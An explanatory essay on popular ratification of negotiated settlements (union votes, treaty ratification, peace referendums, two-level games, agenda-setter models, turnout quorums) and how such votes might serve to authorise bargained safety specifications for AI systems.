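# Popular ratification of negotiated settlements as a model for approving bargained AI rules

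## What it means to ratify a negotiated settlement

Ratification is a yes-or-no decision on whether an agreement takes effect, made by people who did not negotiate it. A few representatives first negotiate a text, usually in private, and then a much larger group, or a legislature acting for it, accepts or rejects the text. States ratify treaties and constitutions this way, and occasionally peace settlements. Voters on both sides of the Irish border approved the Good Friday Agreement in 1998, while Colombian voters narrowly rejected their government's accord with the FARC guerrillas in 2016.

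Some AI safety researchers have recently turned to bargaining as well, hoping to use it to decide, in mathematical terms, what an AI system may and may not do. No popular vote on such a rule is on record, so any account of how a vote would go must rely on theory and the older cases.

### A union contract

Suppose a union has 1,000 members at one firm and their contract is about to run out. A thousand people cannot all negotiate with management, so the union sends a committee of eight. The committee and the managers agree on a draft covering wages, shifts and pensions, which binds nobody yet. The committee takes it back to the members, who vote on the whole text, and if most vote Yes, it becomes the contract.

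Bargainers are the parties, or their representatives, who negotiate the text, here the committee and the managers. Ratifiers are the voters or legislators whose approval the text needs, here the members. A member who likes the wages but hates the shifts cannot strike out the shifts, because the firm may have offered the wages only in exchange for them.

### No deal, and a No vote

The outcome of failed talks and the outcome of a failed ratification vote need separate names. The disagreement point is what each bargainer gets if the talks fail. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls this the "status quo" point and defines it as the payoff to the players in the absence of any agreement. The reversion point is what the ratifiers get if the talks succeed but the members then vote No.

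A No vote on a negotiated settlement sometimes has the same consequences as a breakdown in the first week of talks, but the two can differ. By the time of the vote, union members have a draft and know how far the firm was willing to go. If they vote No, the committee may go back for a better offer, and the law or the old contract may keep the old terms in force. A No vote also threatens the reputation of a committee member who has staked it on the draft, a risk that an ordinary member doesn't face.

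Some invented numbers show how a member's vote on the same draft can depend on what the member expects to follow a No. Suppose the draft is worth $300 a year more to a typical member than the old contract, and a breakdown in talks would lead to a strike that costs the member $500. The committee compares a gain of $300 with a loss of $500 and signs. The member compares the $300 with whatever follows a No, which might be an improved offer worth $900 or might be the strike. If the two seem equally likely, a No is worth $200 on average and the member should vote Yes. If the member thinks the improved offer is 80% likely, a No is worth $620 and the member should vote No. The break-even chance of an improved offer is four in seven, or about 57%.

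Bargaining theorists have long assigned single values to uncertain prospects. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the example of a Mr Smith who knows that a coin toss tomorrow will decide whether he gets a Buick or a Cadillac. A reversion point is often uncertain in a similar way, but voters don't know the odds.

### The Nash bargaining solution

A short paper by John Nash, a mathematician at Princeton, contains the best-known answer to what two reasonable bargainers would agree on. One of his examples is negotiation between an employer and a union. His heavily idealised model assumes that both parties are highly rational and equally skilled, and that each knows the other's tastes completely.

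The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. Write s for a possible agreement, u₁(s) and u₂(s) for what it is worth to each party, and d₁ and d₂ for what each gets with no agreement. Then, among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than no deal, the solution is the s that maximises

(u₁(s) − d₁) × (u₂(s) − d₂).

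Suppose two people can share 100 if they agree on a split and get nothing otherwise. The product of their gains from agreeing is 900 for a split of 90 and 10, 2,400 for a split of 60 and 40, and 2,500, the maximum, for an even split. If the first person has an outside offer worth 20, the product becomes (x − 20) × (100 − x), where x is the first person's share, and it peaks at x = 60. At that split, each person gets the value of walking away plus half of the 80 that only an agreement can create, so a person with a better outside offer gets a larger share.

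Nash used a product rather than a sum because he derived it from conditions that he thought any sensible solution should meet. The parties should not settle on one agreement when another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. If they would pick an agreement from a long list of options, they should also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. He also assumed that utility has no natural unit, so multiplying one party's numbers by ten does not change the solution, and that the parties may agree to settle matters by lottery.

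The proof rescales each party's gains so that the agreement with the largest product of gains sits at (1, 1). No available agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with (1, 1) at the middle of one edge. If every point in the square were available, symmetry and the rule against waste would together select (1, 1). Limiting the choice to the agreements that are actually available removes only options the parties would have passed over, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

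An equal split is a special case that arises when money measures both parties' gains. In Nash's barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of values, Bill gains 12 units and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Much of the formula's appeal for combining strangers' preferences is that nobody has to decide whether one of Bill's units matters as much as one of Jack's.

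Roth showed that replacing Nash's rule against waste with a condition of individual rationality, roughly that each party should do better than with no agreement, leads to the same bargaining solution. That condition guarantees a gain over the disagreement point, but only for the parties in the formula. If the union enters as one party, the formula does not separately include its thousand members or what they expect to follow a No vote.

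### Safety specifications

A safety specification is a precise, often mathematical, statement of what an AI system must and must not do. The idea has a central place in a proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They start from a weakness of ordinary testing: testers who look for dangerous behaviour and find none have not shown that there is none. Engineers in other safety-critical fields must argue positively that a design is safe, and the proposal would hold powerful AI systems to a similar standard, using three components:

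- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which of those effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check, showing that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

One example is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model covers how molecular structure relates to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen and to accept those that are good for human health. The system itself must be able to verify whether the risk of harmful use for a given sequence stays below a cautiously chosen bound.

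Mathematics can't settle how low the bound should be. A tighter bound stops more weapons but also more medicines, and people will disagree about that tradeoff. In their definition, Dalrymple and colleagues say the specification encodes society's risk criteria, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". They also expect formal specifications to make democratic oversight easier, because outsiders can read and dispute a stated requirement, which they can't do with an opaque training process. The verifier can't help people choose the bound, because it can prove that a system meets a specification even if nobody wanted that specification.

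Part of the programme has changed since 2024. ARIA, a British public research agency, backed it with £59 million, originally hoping to build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind verified "gatekeeper" systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as revised in May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on that less likely and puts the effort into verification tools and societal resilience. The question of who sets the specification remains. Ammann argues that as AI takes over proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and asks how those choices can be legitimate to the people they affect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists both balancing competing preferences and building systems guaranteed to meet their specifications as areas for research.

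There is serious doubt about how far any of this applies to open-ended language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that nobody can specify the full range of desirable behaviour for such a model, because people's judgments rest on tacit knowledge and fine trade-offs. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this for chatbots, where even "harmful advice" is hard to define. Specifications look most plausible for systems with a bounded job, such as screening DNA or balancing a power grid.

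### From preferences to a specification

In its 2024 call for research proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asked for "quantitative bargaining solutions" to deal with irreconcilable differences between stakeholders over goals and risk. For example, the specification for an AI system that balances a power grid might cap the expected hours of blackout per year at 1, 5 or 10. Tighter caps cost more, and factories pay most of the cost. Researchers ask households and factories how much each cap is worth to them compared with no agreement, which would leave the grid to human operators. Households report gains of 8, 6 and 1 for the three caps, and factories report 1, 5 and 8. Multiplying the two gains for each cap gives 8, 30 and 8. The Nash solution is the cap with the largest product, 5 hours, and engineers write that number into the specification. A stated method like this for turning many people's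 preferences into one specification is an aggregation procedure. With more parties, the product has more factors. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses that version as one way to define the ideal agreement among everyone a decision affects.

The Nash product is only one candidate. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask each person both to value the options and to mark the acceptable ones. Their rules return the whole set of options to which society consents, which may be empty. Developers already do some aggregation, without calling it that, when they train a language model on conflicting human ratings. Halpern and colleagues explain that the standard method, in an idealised form, ranks each response by how often a random rater would prefer it to a random alternative. This is close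 to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, though few of the raters can have known that their ratings were being used like votes.

### Agreement and authorisation

Nobody votes on the result in any of these procedures. People report what they value, and a method combines their reports into a specification. Levine and colleagues describe a contract as something people freely opt in to because each expects it to be better than their best outside option. They also discuss simulated bargaining, in which models of the affected people negotiate in their place. A simulation may predict very well what those people would have accepted, but they have not accepted the result themselves.

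It helps to distinguish agreement, in which bargainers accept terms among themselves, from authorisation, in which ratifiers allow those terms to take effect. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction for AI development. They treat whether to build and use a system in a given setting at all as a separate collective decision that comes before decisions about data, objectives and design. A householder can sincerely prefer the 5-hour cap to the other two and still not want an AI system running the grid.

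*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes a procedure closer to asking for permission. Stakeholders answer only "accept" or "reject" to a proposed deployment. Accepting means that the proposal is at least as good, by that stakeholder's own criterion, as what would otherwise be deployed. This fallback is a reversion point, and for an AI system it may be quite unclear. It could be the human operators, last year's model, or a rival's product with no specification.

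Agreement and authorisation also give people different reasons to obey. A bargain has authority because its parties consented to it when each could have refused. What each party gets depends on how well it could do without the deal, as with the person who held an outside offer of 20 and left with 60. In a vote, authority comes from giving everyone who must live with the outcome an equal say. An outside offer gives a voter no extra weight, and a majority can bind people who voted against the outcome.

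Ratification is an attempt to secure both a settlement that benefits the membership as a whole and the consent of a majority, but these aims can conflict. Suppose a draft contract gives 450 long-serving members $2,000 more a year and costs the other 550 members $100 each. The membership gains $845,000 overall, so a committee that looks at the total will sign. If members vote in their own financial interest, however, the draft loses by 550 to 450. If the contract instead gave the 550 members $100 each and cost the 450 long-serving members $2,000 each, it would pass, although a committee that considered the long-serving members' interests would never have put it to a vote. A committee that expects a ratification vote therefore has a reason to consider how many members gain or lose, as well as the total gain, while it is still negotiating.

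## How an expected vote changes the bargain

An expected ratification vote can change an agreement before anyone votes. Suppose two bargainers have 100 points to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree. If they need nobody else's approval and leave the public where it was, the Nash solution gives them 50 each. Now suppose the agreement must also pass a popular vote, and voters will accept any share of at least r. Here r is the voters' reversion point, the value to them of a No vote, measured from their present position. If r is 20, the bargainers must offer the voters 20 and divide the other 80 equally, which makes the split 40/40/20.

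The voters approve the first text they see. That result alone doesn't show the vote's effect, because the voters gained their 20 points earlier, while the bargainers were still drafting.

Sometimes the prospect of a No vote ends the talks before anyone votes. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, gives the example of the American and Iranian governments, which both seem to have favoured trading arms for hostages. Their negotiations collapsed as soon as they were exposed to public opinion.

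### Two-level games and win-sets

Putnam, a political scientist, described negotiations of this kind as two-level games. Negotiators try to agree with each other at Level I, and each negotiator's own constituents decide whether to ratify the result at Level II. John Dunlop, a former US labour secretary, reputedly said that a negotiation between two sides usually takes three agreements, one across the table and one on each side of it.

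The idea grew out of an economic summit in Bonn in 1978. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan pledged new efforts to reach 7% growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices by the end of 1980. Putnam argues that a minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding, but could not push it through alone. The summit gave each leader something to offer at home that no domestic deal could have supplied. An American who opposed higher oil prices might accept them in return for an export job created by faster growth abroad. Ratifiers may therefore approve an international package even if they would have rejected their country's part of it on its own.

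A group's win-set is all the agreements it would approve. In the 100-point example, the voters' win-set is every split that gives them at least r. Where both sides must ratify the same text, it must be in both win-sets, and larger win-sets are more likely to overlap. Before the Falklands War of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected them for domestic reasons. Putnam thinks war became virtually inevitable once it was clear that the two win-sets did not overlap.

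The less the ratifiers would lose from a No vote, the smaller their win-set. If r rises from 20 to 40, the voters will no longer accept splits that give them between 20 and 40. Putnam expects workers in two-earner households to be more willing to strike than sole breadwinners, and people in large, self-sufficient countries to be less willing to accept international agreements than people in small, open ones.

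Disagreement among the ratifiers can enlarge the win-set. In Putnam's example, 45% of constituents would accept only agreement A, 45% would accept only agreement B, and 10% would accept either. Both agreements would pass with 55%, so the negotiator can sign whichever one the other side prefers. If instead 90% would accept only A and 10% would accept either, B would get just 10% of the vote, and the negotiator could get only A ratified. Disagreement helps only when people want different things. If they all want the same thing but differ in how much they would risk to get it, as hawks and doves do in many wage disputes, their division makes ratification less certain.

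Requiring a two-thirds vote almost always shrinks the win-set, while strong discipline in the governing party widens it. Low public interest often widens it too, because publicity tends to draw in people who worry less about the talks failing. Putnam gives this as one reason most professional diplomats value secrecy.

Negotiators can also win votes with benefits that appear nowhere in the agreement. Carter's White House offered wavering senators inducements such as public works projects to win their support for the Panama Canal Treaty. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) finds a similar pattern in nuclear arms control. Senators know less than the president about whether a treaty is safe, and they have reason to suspect that a dovish president would sign a bad one. Such a president needs a hawkish specialist in Congress to vouch for the treaty, and the specialist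 can demand something in return. To win ratification of New START, an arms-reduction treaty with Russia, President Obama agreed to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal, a concession that does not appear in the treaty.

Putnam calls it voluntary defection when a party could carry out an agreement but chooses not to, and involuntary defection when the negotiator wants to deliver but the ratifiers refuse. During the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing certain imports for customs, but Congress failed to ratify the change. Congress later promised a straight yes-or-no vote on trade agreements, partly to reassure foreign governments. The prospect of future dealings can discourage a negotiator from cheating, but it doesn't help one who lacks the votes. Outsiders may struggle to tell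 the two kinds of defection apart, and a negotiator who has had second thoughts has a strong incentive to blame the ratifiers.

### The advantage of a difficult constituency

A small win-set makes agreement harder to reach, but it may also improve the terms for the side that has it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument three decades before Putnam, writing in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total. The seller knows this and can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

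Union officials can do something similar with their members. If they want a $2 wage and expect management to offer $1.60, Schelling suggested, they may try to persuade the members that the firm can afford $2 and that any negotiator who gets much less is incompetent. If they succeed, they can no longer settle for $1.60 without losing their positions or their control of the members. Management then faces the threat of a strike that the officials cannot prevent, even though they created the danger.

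Suppose each bargainer in the 100-point example has a separate electorate and no wider public needs a share. Without voters to satisfy, the bargainers would again divide the points equally. If the first bargainer's voters will reject anything below 60 for their side, the split becomes 60/40, because the second bargainer would rather have 40 than nothing. If the second bargainer's voters then insist on at least 45, the demands add up to 105 and no agreement can pass. Schelling himself warned of this risk of stalemate.

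The Schelling conjecture is the claim that domestic constraints help a negotiator. They help only if the other side can see them and believes they are real. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators, a number Panama could check. A dictator's envoys would find it harder to convince the other side that domestic pressure limited them. The other side can respond by insisting that a negotiator secure some room for compromise at home before the talks begin, or that the talks be secret so that neither public can restrict its negotiator.

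Humphreys raises a theoretical objection when reviewing the literature in *Strategic Ratification*. Demanding ratifiers may rule out terms their negotiator wanted as well as terms the negotiator would have disliked, so whether they help on balance depends on the preferences of everyone involved.

One detailed test concerns the Amsterdam Treaty, which the European Union's fifteen member states negotiated in 1997. Hug and König (2002), in *In View of Ratification*, identified the party that held the decisive votes in each parliament and used opinion polls of its supporters to estimate what the party wanted. The negotiators began with an ambitious draft covering 79 issues, and seven governments preferred the existing treaties to it. By the end, the negotiators had dropped 39 issues, and every government preferred what remained to the status quo. They dropped eight of the nine proposals for new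 policies, an area where fourteen of the fifteen governments preferred no change.

Hug and König also estimated how much each government gained between the draft and the final treaty, counting roughly one point for each issue that moved fully its way. A government gained about 11.6 points for every policy area in which both it and its decisive parliamentary party preferred the status quo, and about 5.7 points for every area in which only the parliamentary party did. That gives the conjecture some support, but fifteen countries are too few to be confident about the gap between those figures, and the calculation treats every issue as equally important to everyone. Governments that wanted little change would also have gained from almost any cuts to such an ambitious draft, whatever their parliaments thought.

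Koenig and Slapin's (2004) work on the same treaty suggests that the advantage has limits. A hawkish parliament could strengthen a country's negotiators, and countries with both a hawkish parliament and moderate internal division tended to do best, but highly divided governments did poorly. In trade policy, *Domestic and International Asymmetries in US-EU Trade Negotiations* (2000) attributes the EU's frequent successes against the United States to the bargaining power that EU institutions give EU negotiators.

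These findings probably make the conjecture look somewhat stronger than it is. Researchers can measure who gained from a treaty only if there is a treaty, so the evidence tends to leave out negotiations in which rigid constituencies prevented any agreement. The findings also concern governments and legislatures, and a negotiator may know much less about what several million voters will accept than about what a legislature will.

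### Take it or leave it

A vote gives ratifiers little protection if rejection would leave them badly enough off. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed why with a model of local budgets. An official, called the agenda setter, proposes a budget and wants it to be as large as possible. Voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the law prescribes a fallback budget that the official does not control.

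Suppose the median voter would like a school budget of $10 million and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the fallback is $8 million, the official can propose $12 million and win, because this voter finds it no worse than the fallback. If the fallback is $4 million, a budget of $16 million will pass. If a No vote would close the schools, the official can get $20 million, twice what the median voter wanted. The official loses this power only when the fallback is at least $10 million, since no budget above the fallback can then win a majority.

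Romer and Rosenthal therefore concluded that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can impose some tax without asking them, a result they called seemingly perverse. If every tax needs the voters' consent, a No vote leaves them with no service at all, and that threat lets the official demand so much, even though the rule sounds more democratic.

The 100-point example with a single electorate works in the same way. Suppose that a ceasefire will lapse if the voters say No, leaving them 10 points worse off than they are today, so r = −10. The bargainers can then offer the voters −10 and keep 55 each, and the voters will approve a text that makes them worse off than they are now. They did better with r = 20 only because a No vote would have left them better off.

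A Yes vote shows only that enough voters thought the text at least as good as what would apply if it were rejected, not that they preferred it to the other agreements the bargainers could have reached.

School budget votes in Oregon provide some evidence that fallbacks matter in practice. Before 1987, many districts would have had little or no money to fall back on if voters rejected a proposed budget. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed them at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal find in *The twilight of the setter* that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. School budgets suit the model unusually well because voters decide on a single number and the law states what happens if they reject it.

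The original model also allows only one vote. Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) extended it a year later to cover uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. If a second vote is possible, voters who hope for a better offer may vote No, like the union members in the earlier example. Putnam suggests that this may explain Senator Henry Cabot Lodge's opposition to the Versailles Treaty in 1919. Suppose the voters who face a loss of 10 believe that a No is equally likely to produce that loss or a second text worth 30 to them. A No is now worth 10 to them on average, so r = 10, and the bargainers have to offer 45/45/10. The bargainers would each gain 10 points by convincing these voters that there will be no second text.

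In Humphreys's model, ratifiers can reject an agreement and wait for the next one. He assumes that they prefer every possible agreement to the status quo, so they would have no influence if they could only take or leave a single offer. In his model, though, needing their approval consistently helps negotiators, except when the negotiators are very impatient and the thing they are bargaining over is hard to divide.

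### The size of the majority

So far the voters have acted as one, but the bargainers can write a text that rewards only some of them. Suppose there are 100 voters, each of whom will vote Yes for a share of at least 0.2 points. To satisfy all of them, the bargainers must give up 20 points, as before. Under simple majority rule, they need only 51 votes, so they can give up 10.2 points and leave the other 49 voters with nothing. Under a two-thirds rule, they need 67 votes and must give up 13.4 points. With the higher threshold, the voters get more in total and more of them get a share.

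*Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024) reaches similar conclusions with a much fuller model. In the model, two groups bargain over a fixed surplus, and each has its own rule for how many members must approve the result. A group's total share rises with the majority it requires and does not depend on its size. Inequality within the group falls as the required majority rises, though inequality is greater in larger groups.

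The University of Utah's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* explains the result with an imaginary treaty between the United States and Canada. If ratification required a simple majority of states, Canada could propose terms that benefited only 26 of the 50. Under a two-thirds rule, it would have to please 34, which would make it harder to play the states off against each other.

Sethi and Yoo also find that delegation, in which only some members can influence the proposals, lowers the group's total share. The other members know they cannot shape a better deal, so they settle for less. In a 1944 water treaty, the United States gave Mexico more water from the Colorado River, which mostly served farmers in California, in return for more from the Rio Grande that only Texas could use. The Senate had delegated important parts of the negotiation to its Foreign Relations Committee, whose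 chairman came from Texas. The treaty still needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could favour one state over another. The treaty illustrates the model but does not test it. Delegation could have the same effect in any union that chooses eight of its members to negotiate for a thousand.

*Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (Haller and Holden, 1997) also finds that a supermajority rule can win a group a larger share but creates a risk that a minority will reject an agreement that would have benefited the group. In the example with 100 voters, a two-thirds rule lets any 34 block a text that the other 66 want.

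### When the bargainers do not know the threshold

Putnam points out in a footnote that if negotiators knew exactly what their ratifiers would accept, they would never submit a text that was going to lose. In practice they are often badly informed, especially about the other side. At Bonn they usually misjudged one another's domestic politics.

Suppose the two bargainers in the 100-point example know only that r lies between 0 and 40, with every value equally likely, and that a No will leave them with nothing. If they offer the voters v points, the text passes with probability v/40 and each bargainer keeps (100 − v)/2. On average, each can expect

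(v/40) × (100 − v)/2.

Each bargainer's expected share grows until v = 40, where the text is certain to pass and each keeps 30. They could offer 20, the average threshold, and keep 40 each, but the text would fail half the time and they would average only 20. Moderate uncertainty therefore helps the voters. Most of them would have accepted less than 40, but the bargainers offer the full amount because they cannot tell how much less.

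More uncertainty has a different effect. If r could be anywhere between 0 and 120, the bargainers face the following choices.

| Offer to voters | Chance of a Yes | Each bargainer keeps after a Yes | Each bargainer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 33% | 30 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 42% | 25 | 10.4 |
| 60 | 50% | 20 | 10.0 |
| 80 | 67% | 10 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 83% | 0 | 0 |

Their best offer is 50, and the voters reject it in seven votes out of twelve (58%). In two of those seven, the threshold is above 100 and no offer could have met it. In the other five, the voters would have accepted a higher offer that the bargainers could have made. The bargainers were still right to offer 50, because a higher offer would have given up points in every vote that 50 would win. A defeat at the polls is therefore poor evidence that the bargainers were foolish or that no agreement was possible.

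Putnam notes that if one side may be unable to get a deal ratified, its promise is worth less and the other side will want more in exchange. A negotiator therefore wants to show that the proposed deal is sure to pass and that a slightly less favourable one would probably fail. Before the Bonn summit, Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to see the Germans and later discussed his political problems at length with Chancellor Schmidt. Carter convinced Schmidt that he could not free oil prices immediately but could do it by 1981.

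How much the bargainers concede also depends on what they would lose from a No vote. Suppose each would lose 10 points, perhaps because they have staked their reputations on the text. With r still anywhere between 0 and 120, their best offer rises from 50 to 60, and the chance of rejection falls to one in two. An acceptance constraint, which is a formal requirement that the text be likely to pass, could push them further. If it required an 80% chance of a Yes, they would have to offer 96 and keep only 2 points each.

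## Who votes, on what, and when

The people who negotiate a settlement often also write the rules for the vote on it. They may decide who can vote, whether people vote on the whole settlement or on its parts, how many must turn out, and whether the vote comes before or after the talks. Each choice can change the result even if nobody changes their mind about the settlement.

### One majority or several

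In November 1988 the French government asked voters across France to approve the Matignon accord, a settlement for the Pacific territory of New Caledonia. The accord followed years of violence between supporters of independence, most of them indigenous Kanaks, and loyalists who wanted to remain French. About 80% voted Yes, on a turnout of 37%. New Caledonians made up well under 1% of the electorate, so the accord would have passed even if all of them had opposed it. In New Caledonia, 57% of those who voted were in favour.

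Ten years later, only people who had lived in New Caledonia since 1988 could vote on the Nouméa accord, which transferred more powers from Paris. That rule shut out recent arrivals from mainland France, who mostly opposed independence. The accord passed with 72% of the vote.

After the national vote, the law would be harder for a later government to repeal, which mattered because Paris had rewritten the territory's statute several times in the 1980s. But the vote was weak evidence of local consent, and the 1998 vote provided better evidence.

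A third settlement has stalled, and the choice of electorate hardly matters once the parties have stopped backing the text. Negotiators signed the Bougival accord in July 2025, promising a "State of New Caledonia" with its own nationality. The independence movement had already split. Enbata's *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) recounts that radical groups joined the main pro-independence coalition after the 2024 riots, while two long-standing members, Palika and the UPM, left it. In August 2026 the UPM concluded that the accord was over, according to LNC.nc's *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026), though it wants future talks to keep the new state and nationality. By November the local parties had chosen not to resume talks before the French presidential term ends. LNC.nc's *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) quotes the overseas minister as respecting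 that choice.

Even a purely local majority can approve a settlement that one community rejects. Suppose 700 of 1,000 voters belong to one community and 300 to another. If 525 of the 700 vote Yes and all 300 vote No, the settlement passes with 52.5%. *Letting ‘the People(s)’ Decide*, a study of referendums on power-sharing, cites the political scientist Arend Lijphart's warning that the referendum is a "blunt majoritarian instrument". A rule of concurrent majorities, which requires a majority in each group, would have blocked the settlement in this example. Northern Ireland counted its two communities together in 1998, while Cyprus counted Greek and Turkish Cypriots separately in 2004.

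Officials can apply such a rule by registering voters as members of a community and reporting each community's result. Alternatively, they can avoid labelling anybody by requiring a single majority so large that it must include many people from both communities. In the example, a two-thirds threshold would be too low, because the larger community could supply all 667 votes required. That community could supply up to 700 votes, and a majority of the smaller one is more than 150, so only a threshold above 850 would guarantee a majority in both. Any 150 people could then block a settlement that the other 850 wanted.

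Switzerland instead requires a majority of voters both nationwide and in most cantons. This rule suits countries whose communities live in different regions, but it does little for communities that share the same towns.

Counting each community's votes separately need not require the bargainers to give away many more points. In the earlier example, 100 voters will each vote Yes for 0.2 points, so a single majority takes 10.2 points. If those voters are divided into communities of 70 and 30, concurrent majorities need 36 votes in one and 16 in the other, which takes 10.4 points, and the bargainers can no longer give all the points to one community. The total rises to 15.2 if voters in the smaller community hold out for 0.5 points each, whereas under a single majority the bargainers could have ignored those voters.

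Critics object to this leverage. In the example, 15 No votes in the smaller community can defeat a text that the other 85 people support, which is hard to reconcile with one person, one vote. Negotiators for a large majority are therefore reluctant to accept the rule. Naming the communities in law may also harden the division between them, and people who belong to neither have no obvious group to vote in. But leaders who know that either community can veto the text have a reason to delay the vote until both are likely to approve it. *Letting 'the People(s)' Decide* concludes that a simple majority is appropriate only where the main groups are satisfied enough to produce concurrent majorities anyway.

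### One vote on the whole text

A package vote is a single vote on a whole agreement. Suppose three regions of equal size vote on a settlement with three items, each favouring one region at the expense of the others.

| | North | Centre | South | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | +5 | −2 | −2 | Loses, two regions to one |
| Item 2 | −2 | +5 | −2 | Loses, two regions to one |
| Item 3 | −2 | −2 | +5 | Loses, two regions to one |
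| All three together | +1 | +1 | +1 | Passes unanimously |

If people voted on the items one at a time, they would reject all three and lose a settlement that benefits everybody. Most negotiated settlements are somewhat like this, because each side accepts provisions it dislikes in return for others it wants.

The opposite can also happen, with separate votes approving a settlement that makes every region worse off. Suppose each of three items gives two regions 1 point and takes 3 points from the third, with a different region losing each time. Every item passes by two regions to one, but adopting all three leaves each region with 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. All three regions would reject the settlement if they voted on it as a package.

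Package voting does better in both examples because every voter has to weigh all the effects at once. But it also lets bargainers add clauses that nobody else wants. In the first example, they could add a clause that benefits only themselves, such as one creating well-paid posts in a new ministry, and leaves each region 0.9 points worse off. Every region would reject the clause on its own, but the package would still be worth 0.1 points to each region and would pass. The bargainers' power resembles that of the budget official in Romer and Rosenthal's model.

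The examples also assume that voters add gains and losses at face value. Haider (2016), in *Communicating peace agreements*, reviews research on referendum campaigns that draws on prospect theory, which holds that people are more motivated to avoid costs than to achieve gains. In the first example, each region gains 5 points from one item and loses a total of 4 from the other two. If its voters judge the items separately and give losses more than 1.25 times the weight of gains, they will vote against a package that benefits them. Opponents can make this more likely by talking only about the two items that hurt the region.

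### Turnout quorums

A turnout quorum makes a vote invalid unless enough people take part. *Letting ‘the People(s)’ Decide* finds that researchers in the growing literature on referendums over national and ethnic questions seem to prefer a simple majority, provided most registered voters cast a ballot. The quorum is meant to stop a small, keen minority from deciding for everyone else, but it also gives opponents a reason to stay at home.

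Suppose 1,000 people can vote and the quorum is 500. A settlement has 450 supporters and 350 opponents, and the other 200 people never vote. If all 800 take part, the settlement passes with 56%. If the opponents stay home, they block the settlement, because only 450 people vote and the result is invalid.

A quorum can make a No vote help a settlement pass. Suppose the quorum is 500 and 450 people vote Yes. If 49 opponents vote No, turnout is 499 and the settlement fails. If one more opponent votes No, turnout reaches 500 and the settlement passes with 90% of the vote. Opponents can defeat a settlement by boycotting the vote unless its supporters can meet the quorum by themselves.

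In 2018 the government of what was then Macedonia asked voters whether they supported EU and NATO membership by accepting an agreement with Greece to rename the country. More than nine in ten of those who voted said Yes. But opponents had urged a boycott, and turnout was 37%, short of the required half. Nobody could tell how many non-voters were boycotting and how many did not care. Parliament approved the change anyway. France's 1988 vote on New Caledonia also had a turnout of 37%, but the result stood because France had set no quorum.

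A quorum also doesn't protect a settlement from a poorly informed No. In 1999, Guatemalan voters rejected proposals on indigenous rights from the peace process, on a very low turnout. Haider reports that most Mayans did not understand the issues or the possible consequences, and that neither the government nor the political parties would pay for enough voter education. Even if a quorum rule had invalidated the vote, indigenous people would still have been left without the reforms.

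Lawmakers can avoid rewarding a boycott by counting only Yes votes towards the threshold. If the rule in the example required 400 Yes votes, the settlement's 450 supporters would carry it whether or not the opponents voted. Colombia used a low threshold of this kind in 2016, but a high one is still difficult to meet. In Scotland's 1979 vote on devolution, 52% of those who voted said Yes, but they were only 33% of the electorate, and the law required 40%. Staying at home in effect counted as a No vote, but voting No could not help the Yes side.

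### Mandates before a deal

In a mandate referendum, people vote before or during negotiations to authorise them, not to approve their result. Loizides (2014), in *Negotiated settlements and peace referendums*, argues that leaders in divided societies should consider asking for such a mandate early, while they are still popular. By the time the talks end, public opinion may have turned and outside powers may have fewer rewards to offer. A leader with a mandate can answer rivals who say the leader no longer speaks for the community. The mandate also reassures the other side that the leader can deliver, which reduces the danger of what Putnam called involuntary defection.

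Loizides thinks separate early votes could also make the campaigns less damaging. When two communities vote on a finished text at the same time, each leadership tells its own public how much it has won, and opponents in the other community can use those boasts as reasons to vote No. If each community votes at a time of its own choosing, leaders of one can reassure voters in the other without hurting a campaign of their own.

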